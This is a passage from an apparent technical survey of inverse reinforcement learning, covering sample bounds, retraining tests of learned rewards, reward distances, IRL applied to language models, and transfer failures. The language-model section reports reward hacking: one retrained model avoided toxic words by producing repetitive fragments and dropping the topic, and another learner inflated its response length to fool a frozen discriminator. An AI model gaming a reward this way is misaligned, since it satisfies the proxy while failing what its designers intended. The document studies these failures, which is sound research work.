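recordings are enough to test n candidate rewards. For 10-step episodes, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 880 recordings for one candidate and about 1,800 for 100 candidates.

Testing every possible reward takes more recordings. The error is largest for a reward whose entries all have the most extreme values allowed, and there are 2^(SAH) such rewards, where A is the number of actions. The number of recordings needed depends on the logarithm of this count, which contributes a factor of SAH, so it grows like H³SA/ε². If rewards are linear in d features, d replaces SA.

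Exploration usually requires more data than this. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) compare earlier bounds for learning the feasible set. The table lists the bounds they report, along with those for CATY-IRL, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| Method | Access to the environment | Quantity accurate to within ε | Samples or episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues (2021) | try any action in any state | optimal action values, discounted | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
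| *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) | run episodes from the start | action values of policies that are optimal for the learned reward | H⁵SA / ε² |
| Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) | try any action in any state | the reward values themselves | H³SA(S + log 1/δ) / ε² |
| CATY-IRL, states in a table | run episodes from the start | the gap of every reward | H³SA(S + log 1/δ) / ε² |
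| CATY-IRL, linear MDP | run episodes from the start | the gap of every reward | H⁵d(d + log 1/δ) / ε² |

The first two bounds grow in proportion to S and the next two roughly with S², but the methods can't be ranked by these numbers because the bounds guarantee accuracy in different quantities. A method that runs episodes also can't go straight to a rarely visited state, and each episode contains H steps. Of the three earlier bounds, only the 2023 bound has a matching lower bound, which means that no algorithm can do substantially better at the same task.

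In small environments, CATY-IRL's exploration bound has the same form as the 2023 bound for learning the feasible set, so measuring the gap instead does not reduce the exploration needed. Lazzati and colleagues state that their bound, like the 2023 one, is the best possible up to logarithmic factors when there are many candidate rewards. When there are only a few, exploring separately for each one takes fewer samples, and the factor of S + log 1/δ becomes roughly the number of candidates.

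In large environments, the bound on the number of episodes is much lower for a linear MDP than for a table. With 10,000 states, two actions, ten features and 10-step episodes, the main term is about 2 × 10¹¹/ε² for the table and 10⁷/ε² for the linear MDP. Both are worst-case bounds with unknown constants, so they indicate how the number of episodes grows, not how many a real problem would take.

### When the observer cannot explore

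Exploration can be dangerous. An observer learning from a helicopter pilot, for example, could crash the helicopter by trying other controls to see what they do. In such cases, the observer has only the demonstrator's recordings and perhaps some from another policy that tries more actions. If neither policy ever takes some action, the observer can't learn where it leads, even from infinitely many recordings.

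The always-going demonstrator never takes the other action in the corridor, so an observer who hasn't seen the layout doesn't know that this action leaves the agent where it is. As far as the observer knows, the action might lead from Start directly to Goal. An agent could then earn 9 under the true reward, and the gap would be 0.9 instead of 0. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues use a similar two-step example to prove that no algorithm can estimate the gap reliably in this setting.

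They therefore calculate a best-case gap, which is the smallest that any transition probabilities compatible with the data would give, and a worst-case gap, which is the largest. For the true reward in the corridor, these are 0 and 0.9. A reward is certainly consistent if its worst-case gap is zero and possibly consistent if its best-case gap is zero. The certainly consistent rewards form a subset of the feasible set, and the possibly consistent ones form a superset. *Reward Compatibility* prints these inclusions in reverse, but its definitions imply the order given here. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no other subset or superset learnable from the data is closer to the feasible set.

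In the corridor, the demonstrator's recordings alone don't rule out any state reward. The untried action might do what "go" does, in which case the agent has no real choice and every state reward is consistent, including (5, 0, 1). Very few state rewards are certainly consistent. For these, Road can't be worth less than Goal, because the untried action at Start might lead to Goal. Goal also can't be worth less than Road, because the untried action at Road might leave the agent there. A certainly consistent reward must therefore satisfy r_Start ≤ r_Road = r_Goal, as (0, 1, 1) does but the true reward doesn't.

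Lazzati and colleagues call a general version of this problem "a bitter lesson". If the only data come from a deterministic demonstrator, every certainly consistent reward gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This is because the alternative might lead to the same next state, and then only the immediate reward would matter. Such a reward can't represent a demonstrator who gives up immediate reward for more later, and learning it is close to copying the demonstrator's actions.

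Suppose the observer learns that the other action at Start keeps the agent there. A reward of 0.5 for taking that action, 1 per step at Goal and 0 for everything else is then certainly consistent, because staying forever earns 5 and leaving earns 8.1. The observer can instead accept a positive worst-case gap. The true reward passes with a threshold of 0.9, but so do some rewards that are inconsistent in the real corridor.

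#### Why the older definition fails here

Lazzati and colleagues show that almost nothing can be learned from partial data under the older definition of the feasible set, which requires optimality in every state. The observer doesn't know what the demonstrator would do in an unvisited state, so a reward is certain to be consistent only if it makes every action there optimal, wherever those actions lead. This is possible only if all states at the next step have the same value.

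Suppose the data miss at least one state at every step. Then, at each step from the second on, a certainly consistent reward must give the same amount to all of the demonstrator's actions and to every action in the states the demonstrator never visits. This amount may change from step to step. Only actions that the demonstrator rejects in visited states can receive less. Such a reward can penalise departures from the demonstrated behaviour, but it can't make one state more attractive than another. The definition through J doesn't impose this restriction.

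#### Algorithms for fixed data

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for a deterministic demonstrator. IRLO estimates the transition probabilities from the data and treats the estimates as exact. PIRLO calculates the lowest and highest value each action could have across all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data.

PIRLO then compares these ranges in the states the demonstrator visits. If the lowest plausible value of the demonstrator's action is always at least as high as the highest plausible value of any alternative, the reward is consistent with high probability. If the highest plausible value of the demonstrator's action is below the lowest plausible value of some alternative, the reward is very probably inconsistent. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Unlike an estimated gap, this method can establish exact consistency from finite data if the demonstrator's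 actions are better by a clear margin. Lazzati and colleagues propose using it to check the output of other IRL algorithms and tried it on recordings of highway driving.

Both algorithms need relatively few recordings of the demonstrator. Since the demonstrator is deterministic, one visit to a state reveals its action there, so the number of recordings doesn't depend on ε. If the rarest state appears in 1% of episodes, 300 recordings include it with a probability of about 95%. Both algorithms need more data about the environment, and PIRLO's stronger guarantee adds a term that grows with H⁶.

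CATY-OFF-IRL, the offline version of CATY-IRL, also handles demonstrators who randomise or make mistakes. It averages the candidate reward over the recordings as before, then computes the lowest and highest values the best return could take given the missing transition probabilities. It reports whether the best-case gap and the worst-case gap are each below the threshold. Lazzati and colleagues show that the amount of environment data it needs is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair that the recording policy visits. The method therefore works only for environments with few enough states to list, and they leave an offline method for linear MDPs to future work.

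## Retraining on a learned reward to see whether the behaviour returns

When exact planning is impractical and the suboptimality gap cannot be computed, an observer can instead test the learned reward by training a new agent on it. If the reward explains the demonstrations, the new agent should learn to behave the same way without having seen them.

### Running the test

1. Freeze the learned reward, so that later training can't change it.
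2. Train new policies on it from scratch, using several random seeds.
3. Compare the new policies with the demonstrations, preferably with recordings that played no part in learning the reward.

The training method has to match the behavioural model. In the corridor, an exact optimiser given the true reward always goes, so it can't reproduce a demonstrator who goes nine times out of ten. If the observer fitted the reward by assuming the demonstrator was soft-optimal, the new policy should be soft-optimal too, with the same λ.

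Experimenters who simulate the demonstrator know the true reward, so they can compare the two policies' returns under it. Other observers can compare occupancies or feature totals, count how often the new policy picks the demonstrator's action, or calculate the probability it gives to held-out recordings. These measures can disagree. Suppose the demonstrator goes nine times out of ten and the new policy always goes. The new policy earns 8.1 under the true reward, more than the demonstrator's 7.92, and picks the demonstrator's action 90% of the time. But because it never stays, it gives zero probability to any held-out recording that contains a "stay".

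Action agreement can also mislead by being high for a policy that fails. In a corridor with 20 choices before Goal, a policy that goes 19 times and then stops forever never reaches Goal, but it agrees with an always-going demonstrator in 95% of the recorded states.

### Why the behaviour may not return

If retraining doesn't bring the behaviour back, the learned reward may be wrong, or the optimiser may have failed to find the behaviour it rewards. In the 20-choice corridor, a beginner who flips a coin at each step has less than a one in a million chance of reaching Goal within 20 steps. If only Goal is rewarded and training episodes are that short, the beginner will probably never receive a reward, even though the reward function is exactly right.

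Ties are another reason. Under (0, 1, 1), always going and stopping at Road both earn 9, so different seeds may settle on different policies.

The new policy may also exploit an error in a part of the reward that the demonstrations never tested. Suppose a learned reward correctly gives 1 per step at Goal but also gives 2 for each "stay" at Road. The always-going demonstrator never stays, so its recordings earn the correct 8.1 under this reward. A new agent that tries staying at Road will find that stopping there earns 18, and its true return will be zero.

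To tell these cases apart, the observer can score both the new policy and the demonstrations under the learned reward. If the new policy gets a lower return than the demonstrator, the optimiser did not find the best policy. If the returns are equal but the behaviours differ, the two behaviours tie. If the new policy gets a higher return, the reward ranks some other behaviour above the demonstrated one, and the observer should check where the extra return comes from. In the last example, all of it comes from an action missing from the recordings. Under (0.95, 0, 1), it comes from Start, which every recording includes. A small excess may be harmless if the demonstrator makes mistakes, as the comparison between 8.1 and 7.92 shows.

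### Why a matching policy does not vouch for its reward

Many methods train a policy and a reward together and then report how well the policy imitates the demonstrator. This shows that the training process works, but the reward may be useless by itself.

Abbeel and Ng's method alternates between finding reward weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far and computing an optimal policy for those weights, which it adds to the collection. The algorithm stops when some mixture of the collected policies has nearly the same feature totals as the expert. The agent follows this mixture by picking one policy at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm terminates, and that the number of recordings it needs depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. For the corridor's three states, with one feature each, about 11,500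 recordings are enough to come within 0.5 of the expert's return with 95% confidence. As before, the guarantee covers the policy and not the reward weights.

In the simpler version of the algorithm, the weights are the expert's feature totals minus those of the closest mixture so far. If the expert is the demonstrator who goes nine times out of ten, the expert's totals are (1.10, 0.98, 7.92). The algorithm begins with a policy that stays at Start forever, with totals (10, 0, 0), and stops when the closest mixture's totals are less than 0.05 from the expert's.

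The first weights are (−8.90, 0.98, 7.92), and always going is optimal for them. The closest mixture of the two policies spends slightly too little time at Road, so the second weights are about (−0.04, 0.09, −0.05), which reward being at Road and penalise being at Goal. The optimal policy for these weights walks to Road and stops there. Mixing in this policy 0.9% of the time corrects the shortage, and the algorithm finishes. Under the true reward, the final mixture earns 7.90, almost as much as the demonstrator, but a new agent trained only on the second reward earns nothing.

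The second reward was only a correction to an almost finished imitation. If the match were perfect, all the weights would be zero.

#### Adversarial imitation

The same thing happens in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner gets a higher reward for pairs that look like the demonstrator's. As the learner improves, GAIL retrains the discriminator on the learner's new behaviour.

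Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. With equal amounts of data from both, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a)),

where d_E and d_π are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the learner. When the learner matches the demonstrator, d_E = d_π, so D is 1/2 for every pair they visit. A common choice of reward, log D, is then −0.69 everywhere.

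Once this reward is frozen, a new agent has nothing to learn from it. If the demonstrator goes nine times out of ten, a new soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 goes 26% of the time at Start and 16% at Road, the same rates as with a reward of zero. If the demonstrator always goes, neither the demonstrator nor the matching learner ever stays, so the formula for "stay" becomes 0/0. A neural network will still output a number for "stay", and a new agent may act on it.

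Real discriminators are never ideal, so a frozen one may still contain some useful signal, and how much depends on when training stopped. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a later variant, builds the learner's action probabilities into the discriminator so that a usable reward can remain at convergence.

### Retraining experiments

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran the retraining test on rewards learned from preferences between pairs of trajectory segments. They generated the preferences from a known true reward. They use "sampler" for the policy that trains alongside the reward and "relearner" for a new policy trained on the frozen reward.

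In an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards at each of several training budgets and trained five relearners on each reward. Larger budgets gave the sampler more training between rounds of data collection, without changing the number of preferences. The samplers with larger budgets ran better, but their relearners did worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the skilled samplers mostly produced examples of good running, so the reward learned little about the clumsy behaviour that every new policy starts with. They did not find a significant effect of this kind in small tabular environments, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

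Their second experiment shows more directly how errors outside the data cause failure. The environment has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the true reward is for staying in the inside room. The sampler soon stays there, leaving few recordings of the outside room, and the reward network can assign high values to places with little data. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks reduced these spurious values, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves performed about the same with one network as with five, so the problem was not visible in their returns.

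These rewards were learned from preferences, and rewards learned through IRL don't necessarily fail in the same way. McKinney and colleagues mention an IRL method by Ni and colleagues in which new agents trained on the learned reward matched the expert.

A more recent experiment found mixed results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward with feedback, then trains new policies on the corrected reward with different seeds. Training for longer than during the repair improved results in a pandemic simulation, but training for much longer worsened performance in a glucose-monitoring simulation. The paper concludes that the repaired rewards are broadly robust, but advises using the same number of training steps as during the repair. That advice is sensible, but a reward that passes the test with one number of training steps may still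 fail under a stronger optimiser.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

If the true reward is available, the observer can compare it with the learned one directly. Reward distances do this after removing differences due to shaping and rescaling, which can change every number without changing the ranking of policies. Subtracting one reward from the other would include those differences.

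Gleave and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It replaces each reward with a canonical version,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If R includes a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), all the Φ terms cancel. The EPIC distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation ignores positive rescaling, so EPIC treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and positive scale. It needs neither a trained policy nor the transition probabilities.

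STARC, which Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a family of distances between rewards that uses the transition probabilities. Each one puts both rewards in a canonical form, scales them to length one, and measures how far apart they are. One suitable canonical form is the advantage of every action under some fixed policy. STARC treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping, positive scale or S′-redistribution, which are exactly the changes that preserve the ranking of all policies in that environment.

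The table compares three rewards with the true corridor reward (0, 0, 1). For EPIC, all states, actions and next states are equally likely. For STARC, the fixed policy always goes and the distance is Euclidean. The largest possible values are 1 for EPIC and 2 for this version of STARC.

| Candidate reward | Best behaviour | True return of that behaviour | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.81 for "stay" at Start, −0.9 for "stay" at Road, otherwise 0 | always go | 8.1 | 0.52 | 0 |
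| (0, 0.9, 1) | always go | 8.1 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| (0.95, 0, 1) | stay at Start forever | 0 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

The first reward is the shaped copy of the true reward from earlier, written as a reward on states and actions. It ranks all policies correctly, but its EPIC distance from the true reward is larger than that of (0.95, 0, 1), whose best policy earns no true reward. This is because the shaped copy equals the true reward plus shaping only on transitions that can occur, while EPIC, with these settings, also counts impossible ones, such as a jump from Start to Goal.

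Both distances put (0, 0.9, 1) far from the true reward, even though always going is the only optimal behaviour under it, because agents that earn the same under this reward can earn very different amounts under the true one. An agent that walks to Goal in 91% of runs and stays at Start in the rest earns about 8.1 under this reward and 7.36 under the true one. An agent that always stops at Road also earns 8.1 under this reward, but nothing under the true one. Training that stops before reaching the optimum could therefore end with either agent. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst loss of this kind. A small distance is therefore a stronger guarantee than consistency, but a large one doesn't show that the reward is inconsistent.

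When the true reward is unknown, an observer can still measure the distances between rewards learned with different seeds. If these rewards are far apart, at most one can be close to the true reward.

#### Probing the reward

Another option is to look at what the reward responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, but also that existing saliency methods often highlighted irrelevant changes in the reward, so the maps need careful interpretation. For example, shaping can make a reward respond strongly to a feature that has no effect on which policy is best.

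#### Asking the agent to choose

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask in *Value Alignment Verification* how few questions are enough to check that an agent's values agree with a person's, and they compare this check to a driving test. In the simplest version, the agent is perfectly rational and the person's reward is known. The agent passes if every policy that is optimal under its own reward is also optimal under the person's.

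In the corridor, two preferences are enough to guarantee that always going is the agent's only optimal policy, whatever its exact reward. The agent must strictly prefer going from Start to Goal without delay over staying at Start for one step first, and it must strictly prefer leaving Road at once over waiting there for one step. "Stay" then has a negative advantage in both states. An observer with a learned reward can check both preferences by adding up the reward along each path.

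In general, the test designer has to know which actions are optimal for the person and be able to trust the agent's answers. An agent with the right preferences but a poor optimiser would pass this test and still behave badly.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the policy trained alongside the reward | failure to imitate | a reward that is useless once frozen |
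| Matching feature totals | behaviour that differs in the chosen features | differences in other features, and any fault in the reward |
| Retraining in the same environment | a frozen reward that teaches little, and errors that the new policies find | a wrong reward that produces the right behaviour, and errors that only a stronger optimiser would find |
| EPIC | differences from a known reward, apart from shaping and scale | nothing within its chosen transitions, but it can raise false alarms about impossible ones |
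| STARC | any difference in how two rewards rank policies | differences that matter only under other transition probabilities |
| Probing | reliance on irrelevant features | faults that nobody thinks to look for |
| Value alignment verification | a rational agent whose best policy is bad for the person | poor planning and dishonest answers |

Even a perfect result in the retraining test doesn't identify the demonstrator's reward. The indicator reward, which gives 1 for copying the demonstrator's action in each state, will pass with any competent optimiser.

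### Recovering rewards from language models

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models, where the demonstrator is often a trained model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that stands in for human judgement. If the experimenters choose this reward, they can try to recover it from the trained model's responses and compare the recovered reward with the original.

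Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a reward that scored non-toxic outputs of the trained model above toxic outputs of the original, and used it in a new round of training.

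The recovered reward worked well for the smaller model. The original model produced toxic text in 12.4% of cases on one benchmark. This fell to 6.7% after training on the true reward and to about 6.2% after training on the recovered one, averaged over 15 seeds. When the demonstrator was a badly trained model, the recovered reward increased toxicity to 16.5%. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7% originally, 22.2% with the true reward and 22.3% with the recovered one. The true reward had so little effect on this model that the test could hardly have shown a large difference between the two rewards.

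Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified toxicity about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text, so good classification was not enough to identify a single reward.

#### A reward that failed only in training

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They split pairs of responses, each with one from the trained model and one from the original, into five equal batches. After each batch they update the distribution, and they use its average as the reward for retraining.

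Retraining on the reward from the first batch led to reward hacking, where the model scores highly without doing what the designers wanted. The model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive fragments and abandoning the topic. Over five runs, retraining on the rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Retraining revealed a serious fault in the first reward that a classification test could easily miss.

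Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced ambiguity, because the distribution became narrower with each batch. But narrowing alone is weak evidence, because in their model every informative new pair narrows the distribution, even if the model is wrong about how the responses arose. The later rewards were also learned from more data. The retraining results are better evidence that these rewards had improved.

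#### Results from 2026

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, recovered rewards from versions of Llama-2-7B that they had trained on five known reward models. Their method trains a reward network to distinguish one response by the trained model from several by the original. They then trained the original model on the recovered reward, with the same settings as in the first training.

The table below compares their method with other ways of imitating the trained model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's response to the demonstrator's, so 50% means no preference. KL divergence measures how far a model's response probabilities are from the demonstrator's.

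| Model | Return under the true reward | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.15 | 18.2% | 0.0458 |
| Fine-tuned on the demonstrator's responses | 3.78 | 38.5% | 0.0442 |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% | 0.024 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 49.6% | 0.018 |
| Demonstrator | 4.55 | 50% | 0 |

Retraining recovered about 94% of the improvement in true return. The KL divergence after retraining was low, but the original model's was already 0.0458, so retraining closed only about half of the distance. The best imitator was direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward network, so this is another case where imitation succeeds without an explicit reward. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models, although the paper's introduction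 gives it as 0.89 or higher for all of them.

Retraining should, in theory, work here. Beigi and colleagues treat a whole response as one action and assume that the demonstrator maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Under that assumption, the reward equals the log of the ratio between the demonstrator's and the original model's response probabilities, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. Training the original model on this reward with the same penalty must therefore reproduce the demonstrator. The experiment shows that the network learned the ratio fairly well, but not how the reward would work with a different starting model or a weaker penalty.

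In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) learn a reward for each step of a language model's reasoning from expert solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Their algorithm updates the reward and the policy in turn instead of freezing the reward, and it also uses the correctness of final answers. They report better results than earlier methods, and other uses for the learned reward, such as choosing among candidate answers. The jointly trained policy's benchmark scores can't show whether the reward would teach a new policy from scratch, for the same reason as with McKinney and colleagues' samplers.

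*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Its method, PARED, trains a discriminator on eight features of a response, including length, topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The demonstrations are responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and children. One version keeps training the discriminator on the learner's latest responses, while the other freezes it after its first fit.

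The learner quickly exploited a weakness in the frozen discriminator, which had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations. The learner's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator rated the demonstration as more expert-like than the learner's response in only 7.6% of random pairings. When the discriminator kept training, the average response stayed near 648 tokens.

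| Features and starting model | Win rate, frozen | Win rate, updated |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features, already fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Eight features, not fine-tuned | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length, already fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Without length, not fine-tuned | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The win rates are against the model before any of this training. Removing length almost eliminated the difference, which supports Wiliński and colleagues' explanation of the failure. They had also found large positive weights on length when they probed the frozen discriminator. A single language-model judge produced all the win rates, and the reported uncertainty doesn't cover variation between training runs.

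The learner did better when trained with the updated discriminator, but that doesn't make the discriminator's final state a good reward. By the end of training, it ranked a demonstration above the learner's response in about 54% of pairings, close to chance. Wiliński and colleagues note that the signal weakens by construction as the learner approaches the demonstrations, and their comparison doesn't include a new model trained on the final discriminator.

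## Consistent rewards that fail when the environment changes

The state rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−2, −1, 0) are both strictly consistent with the demonstrator who always goes. Suppose the environment then gains an action called "quit" at Start and Road, which takes the agent to an exit where it stays forever and receives no reward. Under (0, 0, 1), walking to Goal is worth 8.1 and quitting at Start is worth 0, so the agent still walks to Goal. Under (−2, −1, 0), walking to Goal is worth −2 − 0.9 = −2.9 and quitting at Start is worth −2, so the agent quits immediately.

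An agent that maximises (0, 0, 1) heads for Goal, while one that maximises (−2, −1, 0) only avoids Start and Road. In the original corridor, the only way to leave Start and Road was to reach Goal, so both agents took the same path, and no number of recordings could have shown which reward an agent was maximising.

If the exit is worth zero, quitting at Start is better than walking to Goal whenever r_Road + 9·r_Goal is negative. The reward at Start doesn't affect this comparison because the agent collects it either way. If you draw the three state rewards from the same normal distribution centred on zero, quitting is better in about 15% of the draws that are consistent with always going.

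One reward that fails is the true reward with 1 subtracted from every state in the original corridor. Under (−1, −1, 0), walking to Goal is worth −1.9 and quitting is worth −1, so the agent quits. Subtracting a constant made no difference in the original corridor, but it matters here because the exit is still worth zero. If the observer also subtracts 1 per step at the exit, quitting is worth −10 and the agent walks to Goal again. Knowing a reward up to a constant is therefore enough only if the same constant applies to every new state, and the demonstrations contain no information about states added later.

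### Shaping that no longer cancels

A consistent reward can also fail when the states stay the same and only the transitions change. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as long as the shaping term uses the state the agent actually reaches. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a reward on states and actions loses this protection. If T(s, a) is the next state in the training environment, such a reward can absorb the shaping term:

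r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

The number attached to each action is based on where that action led in the original environment. If the action leads somewhere else in a new environment, the terms that previously cancelled along the trajectory no longer do.

The earlier shaped copy of the true corridor reward gives −0.81 for "stay" at Start, −0.9 for "stay" at Road and 0 for everything else. Suppose the corridor changes so that "stay" moves the agent forward and "go" leaves it where it is. An agent with the true reward learns to choose "stay" and earns 8.1. An agent with the shaped copy still loses reward for every "stay", so it keeps choosing "go" and never leaves Start.

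If the shaping term had remained a function of the next state, the agent would have lost reward for standing still, whichever action caused it, and would have walked to Goal in both corridors.

### A reward that is right in training and arbitrary elsewhere

Letting the reward depend on the next state solves the shaping problem but creates a worse one. Take any true reward R₁, any training transitions τ₁, any new transitions τ₂ and any list of numbers L(s, a). Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a reward R₂ with two properties:

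- In training, R₂ has the same expected value as R₁ for every state and action.
- In the new environment, the expected value of R₂ is exactly L(s, a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

In the training environment, R₂ is an S′-redistribution of the true reward, so it induces the same noisy policies and passes every consistency test that the true reward passes. If all the transition probabilities change, then for any policy, some choice of L makes that policy optimal under R₂ in the new environment.

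The proof considers one state and one action at a time. R₂ has an unknown value for each possible next state, and these values must satisfy two linear equations:

Σ τ₁(s′)·R₂(s′) = Σ τ₁(s′)·R₁(s′) and Σ τ₂(s′)·R₂(s′) = L.

Two different probability distributions cannot be multiples of each other, because each sums to one. The equations are therefore linearly independent and always have a solution.

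In the earlier variant of the corridor, "go" at Road fails 20% of the time. If we add 10 to the true reward for each success and subtract 40 for each failure, these adjustments average zero in training. In a new corridor where "go" fails 40% of the time, they average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10 per attempt. Trying to cross from Road is then worth about −7.2, so an agent there prefers to stay forever.

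The theorem shows that such a reward exists, but not that a learning algorithm would select it. The rewards may also have to be very large. If the failure rate rises only from 20% to 21%, an average reward of −10 requires a bonus of 200 and a penalty of 800. With all rewards between −1 and 1, the same increase can change the expected reward by at most 0.02. Limiting the size of rewards therefore gives an observer some protection against small changes, although the theorem sets no such limit.

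The result also requires rewards that depend on the next state. It does not apply to a reward defined only on states and actions, but such a reward may still contain shaping from the training environment, as in the rewired corridor. When the environments' reachable states are very different, Skalse and colleagues expect the learned reward to depend mostly on the learning algorithm's biases. The exit is a small example, since any value assigned to it comes from the algorithm and not from the recordings.

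### Separating the reward from the shaping

Restricting the reward to states leaves much less room for shaping as well. Fu and colleagues use this restriction in adversarial IRL (AIRL), the variant of GAIL mentioned earlier. Its discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the learner's current policy, g is the reward to keep, and h is a potential meant to absorb the shaping. After training, the observer discards h and trains new policies on g.

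As in GAIL, D is ideally 1/2 everywhere once the learner matches the demonstrator, so f equals log π(a | s). For a soft-optimal demonstrator with λ = 1, this is the soft advantage. If the transitions are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, then

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Let Δ = h − V. Rearranging gives γΔ(s′) = r(s) − g(s) + Δ(s). The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so Δ must have the same value at every state that can follow s. The "decomposability condition" of Fu and colleagues requires all states to be linked through shared predecessors, as they are in the corridor. Under this condition, Δ is a constant c everywhere, so g = r + (1 − γ)c. Given a soft-optimal demonstrator, AIRL could therefore in principle recover (0, 0, 1) plus a constant.

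Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that yields the right policy under all possible transitions must also depend only on the state.

#### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. AIRL recovered the true reward when they made the learned reward depend only on the state. When they let it depend on the action as well, AIRL learned a shaped advantage function, and a policy trained with that function under new transitions did only slightly better than random.

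*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then tests transfer in two simulated control tasks. In one, a point moves through a maze to a target. The opening is on the left in training and on the right in the test, so repeating the demonstrated path leads into a wall. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and its two front legs are shrunken and disabled in the test. The table gives the paper's mean scores over five runs in the changed environments, where higher is better.

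| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, used without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the damaged ant, it produced a new gait, in which the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but the score was only about 41% of the score with the true reward. GAIL's policy was nearly optimal for the undamaged ant but failed to move the damaged one forwards at all.

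Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, scored about −41 in the maze and −44 with the ant, with or without the restriction. Fu and colleagues found that GAN-GCL performed poorly even in the original tasks.

Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. When Fu and colleagues trained AIRL on an unchanged running robot, it scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions but 891.9 with a reward on states alone. The expert scored 1,811.2. Comparing the two rewards only in the training environment would have favoured the state-action reward, which transfers less well.

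*Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) later adapted AIRL to environments with automatically generated levels. Experts gave demonstrations on only a small, fixed set of levels, and the learned rewards were good enough to train near-expert policies on levels outside that set.

#### Gaps in the theory

The main theorem of Fu and colleagues covers any transitions that meet the decomposability condition, but it can fail when transitions are random. In the earlier example, every action leads to a uniformly random state. All states are linked, as the condition requires, but a soft-optimal agent behaves the same way under every state reward, so its behaviour cannot identify the reward. The proof assumes that if every action leads to the same average potential, all possible next states must have the same potential. That is true when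 transitions are deterministic but not when they are random.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* raises a similar objection to earlier conditions for recovering rewards that don't depend on actions. It finds the conditions imprecise about the role of actions and, on some interpretations, too weak. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that random transitions instead require actions whose effects vary enough that only a constant Δ has the same expected value after every action. Otherwise, some shaping can remain in the recovered reward. The lecture note also observes that AIRL uses one sampled next state at a time, whereas the Bellman equation averages over next states.

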